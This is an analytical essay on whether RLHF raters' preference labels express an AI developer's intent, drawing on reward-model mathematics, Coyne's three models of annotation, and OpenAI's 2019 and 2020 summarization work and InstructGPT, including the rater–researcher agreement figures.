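# The delegation argument: whether raters' judgments count as an AI developer's intent

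## What the delegation argument claims

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge the models' outputs, then train the models on those judgments. Researchers call these people raters, labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, and call each recorded judgment, usually that one output is better than another, a label. According to the delegation argument, the labels count as the intent of the developer, the organisation that trains the model and decides how it should behave. The developer chose and instructed the raters and accepted their work, so their judgments are its own, much as a letter drafted by a secretary is the employer's once the employer sends it.

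A common reply to worries about misdirected AI is that a capable system could understand what its designers intended. This assumes that such an intent exists. Much of the training signal comes from people outside the design team, so anyone who gives this reply has to explain how those people's choices express what the designers wanted.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A user asks a chatbot to help write a business plan for a tobacco company. One possible output mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then gives a structured plan. Another starts with ethical concerns and lists questions to consider before any plan. The prompt and both outputs come from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's document on how its models should behave. Suppose a developer shows this pair to a rater, who picks the output that starts with ethical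 concerns.

A rater typically sees a conversation and two possible answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique of that name (RLHF), uses a pair of ChatGPT replies to show that the answers can be so close in content that it is hard to choose correctly. Very little of the rating process is recorded. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis usually contain the prompt, the candidate replies, a mark for the preferred one and often a timestamp. The tobacco label would look the same whether the rater disapproved of smoking, thought the guidelines required a caution, or found the business plan dull.

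By this point the developer has usually fine-tuned the model on example replies. It now trains a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. The reward model gives every output a score r. Under the standard statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

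Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels, which raises each chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's. The tobacco label therefore widens the gap in favour of the ethical questions.

If nine of ten raters preferred the plan, a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would score the plan about 2.2 points higher and model the tenth rater's choice as noise, even if only that rater had understood the instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The formula estimates what raters choose and doesn't refer to the developer, so reading the scores as the developer's preferences requires a further assumption, which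 the delegation argument defends.

In the last stage the main model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Raters need not see any of this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage. A preference that the reward model picked up from the tobacco comparison could thus shape the reply to someone who wants to open a brewery, a case on which no rater gave an opinion. (Some labels come from other AI models or from automatic checks. The delegation argument concerns the human ones.)

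### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The developer trains its model on labels that raters produce.
2. Instructions: the developer tells the raters what to look for and answers their questions.
3. Selection: the developer hires raters whose judgment it trusts and drops those whose judgment it does not.
4. Ratification: the developer accepts the finished labels by training on them, when it could have thrown them out.
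5. When one party instructs people, selects them and accepts their work, the judgments in that work count as that party's own.
6. So the raters' labels count as the developer's intent.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave a short version of the argument in 2022, when they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and "by proxy" to those of OpenAI. The premises about instructions, selection and ratification describe a company's practice, so their truth can vary from project to project. Premise 5 is the general principle, and similar principles are accepted elsewhere. In agency law, for example, someone who knowingly accepts an act done in their name can be bound as if they had authorised it beforehand.

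Instructions convey the developer's judgment only in the cases they settle. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A reply can aim to describe the possible causes accurately, send the user to a doctor, and calm the user down. All three aims are desirable, and the reply a rater prefers depends on how that rater ranks them. Buyl and colleagues call this room for choice "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes the rater's task as interpreting the request, matching it to principles that may be vague or in conflict, deciding which principle takes priority, and only then choosing. If the developer never gave a ranking, the label reflects the rater's ranking. A rater told only to prefer helpful and harmless outputs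 could defend either choice in the tobacco case.

A developer can answer that it selects raters who share its outlook because they will tend to fill the gaps as it would have. This is a reasonable thing to expect of a rater, but it does not show that any particular label matches the developer's judgment. If a rater agrees with the developer on nine out of ten test comparisons, and the real work resembles the test, about one label in ten will differ from the developer's judgment, and the dataset will not include a record of which ones. Of the three grounds, only ratification comes after the label exists, so only ratification could apply to a particular label. Someone at the developer would have to look at that label to ratify it.

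### What "counts as the developer's" can mean

The conclusion of the argument has at least three readings. On the responsibility reading, the developer is accountable for the label, so if training on it causes harm, the developer owes an explanation and perhaps damages. On the entitlement reading, the developer has a right to use the label because it paid for it under a contract. On the intent reading, the label is a statement of what the developer intends.

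The tobacco example shows that a developer can be responsible for a rater's label, and entitled to it, even when the label contradicts what the developer says it wants. OpenAI has published its own verdict on the two replies. Under a heading about assuming the user's best intentions, it marks the business plan as compliant and the ethics-first reply as a violation. Suppose OpenAI had bought the rater's opposite label and trained on it. If its model then lectured people about their business ideas, OpenAI would be responsible, since it could hardly refer the complaints to the rater. OpenAI would also be entitled to the label, because the rater was paid and handed over the work.

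OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with its Model Spec, and it treats such cases as serious bugs. By calling the behavior a bug, a developer accepts responsibility for it but denies having intended it, and those two positions are consistent. OpenAI adds that it may fix the mismatch by changing either the behavior or the Spec, so a developer can also decide that it likes what its raters' labels have produced. In that case, the labels prompted the developer to form a new intention rather than expressing one it already had.

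Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these readings. Premise 5 is easy to accept when it is about liability or ownership. An employer can owe compensation for a delivery driver's crash without having intended it. But knowing who is liable doesn't help a system learn what its designers meant.

### Case-level intent and deferring intent

A defender of the intent reading still has to say what kind of intent the label expresses. Case-level intent is a view the developer holds, or would reach on reflection, about the particular outputs being compared. Deferring intent is an intention to accept whatever the raters choose, without a view on the particular case.

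Suppose again that the rater picks the ethical questions and the developer would have picked the plan. The label is a mistake relative to the developer's case-level intent, and the reward model learns that mistake. It is not a mistake relative to deferring intent, because the developer meant the rater's choice to stand. But this does not mean the developer intended its model to open with ethical questions. Similarly, a diner who lets the waiter choose and receives the fish has no complaint, but never wanted fish in particular. A system that traced this label back to what the developer meant would arrive at "whatever the raters prefer", and would then have to study the raters.

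A developer can have an intent about a particular case before anyone labels it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first public draft reflected documentation that the company already used. For most comparisons, though, nobody at the developer has seen the outputs, so its case-level intent is at best the view it would reach if asked. Sometimes that view is easy to predict (the tobacco verdict presumably covers the brewery), but sometimes it is not. *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's report on a survey about model behavior, describes the Spec as inherently underspecified and says that it is not feasible to determine objectively how it applies to a set of replies. Internal reviewers could supply what OpenAI calls the "gold-standard intended interpretation" for a given case, but not for all of the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the project needed.

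Deferring intent needs evidence too, and a request for people's own preferences is weak evidence of it. OpenAI's survey asked about 1,000 people, who were not production raters, to rank four replies to each prompt by their own preferences. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model that OpenAI had told to apply the Spec. The company used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. This was consultation, because a developer with deferring intent would have accepted even the answers it did not welcome.

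A developer that defers to its raters' preferences may also find that raters often have none. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Verdicts can therefore depend heavily on whose answers are kept, but this doesn't by itself show that the removed annotators had no real views. If the paper's explanation is right, it weakens the case for deferring intent more than the case for case-level intent, because a rater with no opinion on tobacco can still apply a clear guideline correctly, but a developer can't follow preferences its raters don't have.

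### Extension, evidence and authority

The role a developer gives its raters determines which of these intentions it can claim. Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. On the extension model, raters extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers lack the time or resources to decide themselves, and they should answer as they think the designers would. A question such as "Which best fits company policy?" fits this model. On the evidence model, raters supply independent evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers. On the authority model, raters have some standing to decide how the system should behave because of who they are. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such standing, but a group might acquire it as a random or representative sample of the population, a sort of "mini-legislature",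 and probably only if the developer consents.

The delegation argument needs the extension model, because only under that model is the tobacco label supposed to be the judgment the designers would have made. If the label is treated as evidence that the public dislikes chatbots that help cigarette makers, it gives the designers a reason to reconsider, but it is information about the public. Under the authority model, the label gives the designers a reason to comply even if they still think the plan was the better reply, so it cannot be a statement of what they think.

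If designers judge that a rater got a comparison wrong, Coyne writes, they have "no reason at all not to overrule" the rater, because the rater's whole role was to reflect the designers' own view. On this model, a label is a report of the developer's intent, and that report can be false. The intent reading therefore fails for exactly those labels that the developer would reject if it saw them, even if the developer instructed the raters, selected them and accepted their work.

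An intent to defer can rescue the disputed labels only in part. Coyne allows that designers may want the model to follow the community's sense of what is harmful, and will then choose raters who are good at tracking it. This modest deference fits the extension model, but it leaves the designers free to overrule a rater who has misjudged the community. If the rater's choice stands whatever the designers think, the deference looks much more like authority, and Coyne holds that extension and authority cannot be combined. Choosing raters for their agreement with the designers, and overriding them when they deviate, removes the independence that authority depends on. The selection of raters that supports the delegation argument therefore counts against the deference that would protect its weakest labels.

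Coyne's models also help explain why people conflate responsibility and intent. Under the extension model, responsibility tends to stay entirely with the developer. The evidence and authority models disperse some of it, because they give the developer grounds for not interfering. Coyne warns of something close to "agency laundering", in which a company advertises its raters as independent while controlling their judgments, and so appears to shed responsibility that it still has. A developer that invokes delegation avoids this, since it claims the labels as its own. Whether the labels match its intent is a separate and partly empirical question. It depends on how often raters choose what the developer would have chosen, and on what the developer does when it checks their work and disagrees.

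## OpenAI's summarization projects of 2019 and 2020: when developers rejected their raters' judgments

OpenAI's researchers gathered evidence on both questions in two early projects. They used raters' choices to train language models to summarize text, and they made some of the same choices themselves so they could see how often the raters agreed with them. Both projects predate ChatGPT. The first, in 2019, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The researchers trained it on their raters' labels and then rejected the judgments behind those labels. In the second project, in 2020, they tried to get raters to judge as the researchers did, which comes close to a best case for the delegation argument.

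### What OpenAI asked its raters to do in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the model on four tasks. Two concerned style, and required the model to continue a passage from a book in a way that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. The other two were summarizing news articles and summarizing Reddit posts. For every input, a rater picked the best of four outputs. Showing four at once made better use of the time the rater spent reading the input.

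In short instructions, the researchers described a good summary of a Reddit post as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that includes information that isn't in the post. They did not rank these aims or mention copying. They also supplied about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves.

Scale AI, a data-labeling company, recruited the raters and controlled the quality of their work. It first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. It then collected comparisons on which several of them agreed, mixed these into the work of a larger pool of freelancers, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Scale sometimes also checked answers against a small number of labels from the researchers, but freelancers mostly kept the work by agreeing with Scale's trusted labelers. OpenAI had therefore delegated much of the selection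 of raters, as well as the judging.

For summarization, the researchers collected labels while the model was still training, so that raters would see its latest outputs. Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. The delegation argument treats training on a label as ratifying it. In this project, training often came before anyone could have formed an opinion of the labels. (OpenAI repeated that order of events in April 2025, when it disowned user feedback after releasing a GPT-4o update trained on it.)

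### How the model learned to copy

After training on 60,000 labels per dataset, the model mostly copied from the text it was summarizing. It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. It copied the first three words of a Reddit post in 28 percent of cases, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi".

Raters preferred the model's copied summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. They also preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to the human-written summary for 97 percent of Reddit posts and 89 percent of news articles. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

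Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for the raters' preference for copying. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told raters to penalize inaccuracy. They checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the text supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. If this is the whole explanation, the raters applied their instructions correctly, and the instructions left out something the researchers cared about. But it does not explain why raters would prefer copied sentences to an accurate summary by a person. The second explanation, which the researchers suspected also played a part, was that raters were saving time, because copied text is quick to recognize.

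Which explanation is right matters little for the delegation argument, because under both the labels didn't match what the researchers wanted. OpenAI had instructed the raters, paid a contractor to select them and trained on their work. It was responsible for the resulting model, and nobody doubted its right to use the labels. The case counts only against the claim that the raters' judgments were OpenAI's intent. A defender can reply that the argument's premises were barely true in 2019, because OpenAI delegated carelessly, giving thin instructions and leaving the selection of raters to a contractor. The agreement rates give this reply some support.

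### How often raters and researchers agreed in 2019

For each of two tasks, positive style and Reddit summaries, two researchers labeled 100 comparisons that five raters had each answered. Raters chose among four outputs, so two people guessing at random would agree 25 percent of the time. On style, a researcher and a rater agreed 44 percent of the time, and two researchers agreed 62 percent of the time. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 38 percent and 61 percent.

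These numbers come from a table in the paper's appendix. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues instead say that researchers and raters agreed 38 percent of the time for style and 46 percent for Reddit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats those figures. In the table, these are the rates at which raters agreed *with each other*. The table is the better guide because it lists all the pairings side by side with margins of error.

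If the table is right, raters on the Reddit task agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the researchers. Carelessness alone would not produce this. If everyone were aiming at the same answer and raters simply missed it more often, a rater should agree with a researcher more often than with another rater. This happened on style, where raters agreed with researchers 44 percent of the time and with each other 38 percent.

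A rough calculation makes the contrast sharper. Agreement can be corrected for chance with the formula

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If there is one right answer, and people err independently and pick each wrong answer equally often, the corrected agreement between researchers and raters is the geometric mean of the corrected agreement inside each group. On style this predicts that researchers and raters agree about 47 percent of the time, close to the actual 44. On Reddit summaries it predicts about 52 percent, and the actual figure was 38, with a margin of 5 points. So the Reddit raters seem to have shared some standard that the researchers did not. A taste for copied sentences is the obvious candidate, although these particular comparisons came from the model before its training, when it copied much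 less. Another possibility is that raters and researchers stumbled over different comparisons, and 100 comparisons are too few to settle the matter.

### Teaching raters the researchers' standard

The 2020 project began from this failure, and several people from the earlier team worked on it. In describing how labels were collected, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) quotes the earlier paper's finding of a "mismatch" between the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn and the quality the raters judged. It reports that the raters considered the resulting summaries high-quality, while the researchers considered them fairly low-quality. OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, says more mildly that raters often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average.

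This time the researchers defined the goal as summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. This is almost exactly Coyne's extension model, and it came two years before ChatGPT and six years before Coyne's paper.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and talked through their disagreements with them before writing instructions for everyone else. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed a reason to rush. New raters went through a paid training round. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the weakest.

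The researchers kept supervising raters once the real work had begun. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. Between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom and show raters these cases. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours or on video calls. The researchers also stopped collecting labels during model training and gathered them in large batches, which left time for checks. Ouyang and colleagues kept the onboarding and the chat room for InstructGPT two years later.

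On a set of Reddit comparisons that the researchers had also labeled, raters now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Raters now chose between two summaries, so guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. The table shows the rates for both projects, with chance-corrected values in brackets.

| Task | Two raters | Researcher and rater | Two researchers |
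|---|---|---|---|
| Positive style, 2019 (four options) | 38 ± 2% (0.17) | 44 ± 5% (0.25) | 62 ± 5% (0.49) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 (four options) | 46 ± 2% (0.28) | 38 ± 5% (0.17) | 61 ± 5% (0.48) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (two options) | no figure for the same comparisons | 77 ± 2% (0.54) | 73 ± 4% (0.46) |

On Reddit summaries, the corrected agreement between researchers and raters was 0.17 in 2019, far below the 0.48 among researchers. In 2020 it was 0.54, slightly above the 0.46 among researchers, though the difference is well within the margins of error.

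The two projects differ in ways that correcting for chance does not remove. The 2020 team used larger models and only posts whose original summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths. It also left out every comparison on which a rater or researcher had expressed indifference, which removed some of the cases where people were most likely to disagree. Agreement between researchers in 2020 also varied with the outputs being compared, from about 65 percent on the hardest pairs to about 80 percent on the easiest. Comparing researchers with raters within each project is therefore safer than comparing 0.17 with 0.54 directly. The raters were far behind the researchers on the Reddit task in the 2019 project but not behind at all in the 2020 project.

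The 77 percent also comes from a favorable part of the data. Weighting raters by how much they worked, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the labels used to train the reward model agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time. They knew that combining several raters' choices could raise agreement. On comparisons that enough raters had answered, the most common choice among three raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, against 72 percent for a single rater. They still usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many labels as possible. This was a sensible use of the budget, but it means that OpenAI knowingly accepted labels that matched its judgment less often than they could have.

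### What 73 percent agreement can mean

The delegation in 2020 looks like a success when measured against the researchers' agreement with each other. They disagreed among themselves more than a quarter of the time, so the developer could hardly complain if a rater disagreed with it as often. But the disagreement among researchers also raises the question of what the raters were agreeing with.

Suppose first that the researchers share one standard, that every comparison has a right answer under it, and that each researcher finds the answer with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

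p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, so p ≈ 0.84.

If a rater finds the right answer with probability q, then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.77, so q ≈ 0.90.

On these assumptions, a researcher matches the shared standard about 84 percent of the time and a rater about 90 percent. This would strongly support the delegation argument, because the raters would express the developer's intent more reliably than the researchers who hold it, much as a good copy editor applies a newspaper's style guide more consistently than the editors who wrote it.

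Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but the researchers value different things in a summary. In each comparison, 84 percent of them prefer one summary and 16 percent prefer the other. Two researchers picked at random will again agree 73 percent of the time, because the formula is the same, with p now standing for a share of people. OpenAI then has no single view for a rater to get right, and the label matches either the majority's preference or the minority's.

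Alternatively, the researchers might all give the same answer on 46 percent of comparisons and in effect choose at random on the rest. Any two of them would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which also comes to 73 percent. A rater who chose the researchers' answer in the first group would be extending their judgment, while a rater choosing in the second group would be deciding something the developer had left undecided.

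The vote among three raters is some evidence against this last possibility in its pure form. If people all agreed on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, a majority of three raters would match a researcher no more often than a single rater does. If raters instead make independent mistakes about one standard, and the 72 percent rate at which they agreed with each other across the training data also applies to these comparisons, taking the majority should raise agreement with researchers from 72 to about 78 percent. It rose to 77 percent. But divided opinion could also produce this rise, because when most people in a group prefer one summary, the majority of any three is more likely than a single rater to match another person, whether or not the minority is mistaken.

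Agreement rates can't settle whether raters' judgments count as the developer's intent, because they record only how often people made the same choice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among annotators, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic part. An agreement rate combines the two. Agreement among raters is even less informative about the developer's intent. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and compared this with the 73 percent among Stiennon's researchers. The figure shows that their raters were fairly consistent with each other, but raters who shared a taste the developer disliked would be consistent too.

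The raters' instructions are another reason to think that some of the disagreement in 2020 came from differing standards. They listed six qualities of a good summary, starting with whether it captures the essence of the post, followed by clarity and then accuracy. Qualities near the top deserved more weight, but there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading them off, and raters were to learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

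Stiennon and colleagues give an example chosen for its difficulty. A woman writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14, and worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other reports only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the broader summary and three the accurate one. A rater who read everything carefully and followed the instructions could have chosen either.

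Later work on chatbots found many cases like this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why raters disagreed in two datasets of chatbot replies, and concluded that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. Identifying the causes also took judgment, and the three authors who classified a sample of disagreements reached a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.6. The evidence is also about raters, and a developer could have a firm view about necklaces even if its raters disagree.

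Experts may not share a common standard either. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the disagreement among experts who tested the safety of mental health AI was "framework-based and normative". If experts can start from different frameworks, so can a developer's researchers. A company that hires specialists to judge difficult outputs may have to choose between frameworks before it can treat any of their labels as its own.

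Giving researchers the same comparisons again a few weeks later might help separate error from disagreement. A researcher who reverses a choice probably slipped or never had a firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters can be very inconsistent. One scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also point out that such a test would miss disagreement about the criterion, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive would both look consistent. Detecting that disagreement requires asking for their reasons or analyzing their answers across many cases.

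### What happens when researchers discuss a case

The researchers' agreement rose to about 95 percent when they had discussed comparisons. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that the developer had, or could form, a common view, because discussion should not have brought the researchers so close if their standards were fixed and far apart.

However, researchers can reach agreement through discussion in different ways. In the wedding case, one researcher might not have noticed that the broader summary misreports the post. Once a colleague points this out, both choose the accurate summary. They already shared a standard, and the first choice was a mistake. But perhaps both noticed the error and disagreed about how much it mattered. They might then settle on a rule, such as accepting a small inaccuracy in exchange for better coverage. The rater could not have been following that rule,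 because it did not exist when the rater chose. If the rater's choice matched it, that was due to luck or similar instincts. Researchers may also give way to a more senior or more stubborn colleague.

A better experiment would give the same comparisons to two groups of researchers working separately. If the groups' answers matched about 95 percent of the time, the researchers would probably be uncovering a standard they already shared. If each group agreed internally but the two groups matched only about 73 percent of the time, discussion would be creating the agreement. Stiennon and colleagues report the 95 percent figure without a margin of error and do not say how they chose the cases, so it is limited evidence.

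Even on the favorable interpretation, the 95 percent figure supports only one version of the delegation argument. Case-level intent includes the view a developer would reach on reflection, and the figure suggests that these researchers could usually reach a view about a summary. But they had nearly 65,000 comparisons and reflected together on only some of them.

### A developer without a settled view

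A developer can also change its mind, on reflection, about judgments it has already rejected. In 2020, as in 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. This time the researchers examined 143 of these judgments, including 20 in which the raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In those 20 cases, 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it, probably because news sites had written them as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. The researchers concluded that they generally agreed with the raters.

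In 2019 OpenAI had treated this same preference as evidence that its raters were evaluating the wrong thing. The reversal shows that a developer's disagreement with a label is weak evidence about its considered intent. On some of the news articles, the raters OpenAI overruled in 2019 may have been closer to what its researchers would have thought after reading carefully. The reversal covers only news articles, though, and the researchers looked most closely at the cases where raters felt most strongly. It doesn't show that the 2019 raters were right about Reddit posts, or that copying is a good way to judge a summary.

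Sometimes the developer has no considered view for raters' judgments to approximate. A longer summary can cover more but takes longer to read, and Stiennon and colleagues call the balance between length and coverage an arbitrary decision. Their raters tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. The researchers estimated the effect of this. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70 percent of the time, and 65 percent after a correction for length. If the researchers had no view on the right length, the raters' preference filled a gap in the researchers' intentions, even if OpenAI was happy to adopt it afterwards.

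Stiennon and colleagues did not expect their approach to suit every task. They write that what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard" for tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommend hiring people from the groups that the technology affects and letting them help define good behavior. This is closer to Coyne's authority model than to the extension model they had used themselves.

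## InstructGPT: written instructions and a screened team of raters

Two years after the summarization project, OpenAI used the same method on nearly any task its customers might give a language model. Four people from that project took part, despite their doubts about using researchers' labels as the standard for such varied tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called the resulting family of models InstructGPT. These were GPT-3 models that follow users' instructions, and they were a precursor of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. These raters wrote example answers, then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking four outputs produces up to six pairwise labels and ranking nine produces up to 36, so a rater who misunderstood one prompt could add dozens of mistaken labels.

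### Whose preferences the model learned

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers name three groups they were aligning the model to. The first is the raters, who produced the data and disagreed with each other on many examples. The second is the researchers themselves, and "by proxy" OpenAI, because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The third is OpenAI's customers, who had submitted about 80 percent of the prompts used for the training rankings.

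The researchers give the clearest statement of the delegation argument by a developer when they write about themselves, and Coyne quotes it as an example of the extension model. The statement relies on instructions alone. The researchers also screened the raters and trained the model on their labels, but they don't give either as a reason for calling the preferences their own.

A problem with this reasoning is that customers influenced the labels too, so the labels would also express the customers' preferences. The researchers accept this, and say they were "implicitly aligning" to what customers found valuable. But customers who submitted prompts did not, by doing so, judge which of nine outputs was best. The researchers' influence was more relevant because they told raters how to choose, while customers mostly supplied the prompts. How far the labels express the researchers' preferences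 depends on how much the instructions determined the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this, and write that the exact effect of different instructions on the labels needs more study.

The phrase "by proxy" also implies that the research team spoke for the company. The paper does not describe anyone outside the team approving the instructions. A team can often speak for its employer, but whether this one did depends on OpenAI's internal arrangements, which can't be determined from the raters' work.

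The researchers wanted a model that does what its user wants, so they asked raters to infer what the writer of each prompt intended. They acknowledge that a rater, who sees only the prompt, may guess wrong. One of their example prompts is "start with where". They told raters to skip very unclear prompts, but raters still had to guess at many that were somewhat unclear. A wrong guess defeats the intentions of both the researchers and the user, even if the rater followed every instruction.

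### What the instructions settled

The paper includes an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluation, in which raters judged the finished models. For the training labels, the researchers had given raters a different order of priorities. The excerpt is therefore good evidence of how precisely the researchers could put their judgment into writing, but weaker evidence of what raters were responding to when they labeled the training data.

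Much of the written guidance is specific. Raters should prefer clear language, penalize rambling, and not assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the output should not invent the user's weekend plans, but it can make up a context for an email to Socrates. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise, not just call the matter unclear. A rater who marks down an evasive answer about Clinton applies a decision the researchers had already made, so that judgment does express their intent for that case.

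The researchers also wrote a rule for conflicts between aims. Raters should usually rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They should favor the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task does not seem to be in a high-stakes domain such as therapy or legal advice. If two outputs are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, the one more likely to harm the end user should rank lower, and if that isn't clear, the two should tie. In borderline cases, raters should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers told raters to use their "best judgment" in any cases that remained difficult.

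Under this rule, a rater comparing responses to the tobacco prompt would find the business plan much more helpful than a list of ethical questions. Planning a company is not obviously the kind of high-stakes task the researchers had in mind, so the ranking depends on whether the plan is only slightly less harmless than the questions. A rater who thinks of one more small firm in an existing market would consider the difference slight and choose the plan, while one who thinks of the firm's customers getting lung cancer would consider it larger and choose the questions. Both would have followed the instructions, but the rule still improves on the summarization guidelines because it reduces their disagreement to how much less harmless the plan is.

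Coyne objects that a rater who has to judge whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" won't know whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or a personal sense of those words. The definitions and examples in the excerpt partly answer this objection by showing what the researchers meant. For borderline cases, however, the researchers told raters to consider which output they would like to receive themselves. This supports Coyne, because a rater who is extending the researchers' judgment should consider which output the researchers would choose.

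Written instructions can also contain mistakes. The paper prints the complete instructions for a separate test of toxic language. They introduce a scale from 0 to 2, but then define "continuity", or how plausibly an output continues the given text, on a scale from 1 to 7. A later passage gives a continuity score of 2 as an example of a plausible output, although 2 is near the bottom of the longer scale. The 2 is probably left over from an earlier draft. A sensible rater would work this out and rank the outputs as the researchers wanted, but would be correcting the researchers' text by guessing their intent.

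Early in the project, the researchers asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". This required too much speculation about how someone might eventually use the output, so the researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class. They kept revising the instructions during the project, partly because they came to better understand what they wanted to measure. An early label could therefore be faithful to instructions that they later changed.

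All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Yet the training raters agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons. People can feel sure of what a task requires and still understand it differently. The raters who chose to answer the survey may also have been more contented than the others.

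Even a rater who correctly follows an instruction that the researchers endorse can produce a label they would reject. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the model hedges partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may have rewarded hedged answers even to easy questions, and the reward model would have learned from this. If so, the researchers wanted humility and asked for it, but did not intend to reward it in answers to easy questions like this one.

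### Helpfulness first, but only in training

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when these aims conflicted during training. But in the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

The researchers had practical reasons not to put harmlessness first in training. They would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request. Toxic text is harmful coming from a public chatbot, but useful to a customer who needs examples for training a toxicity filter. A model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. The researchers left these decisions to future work.

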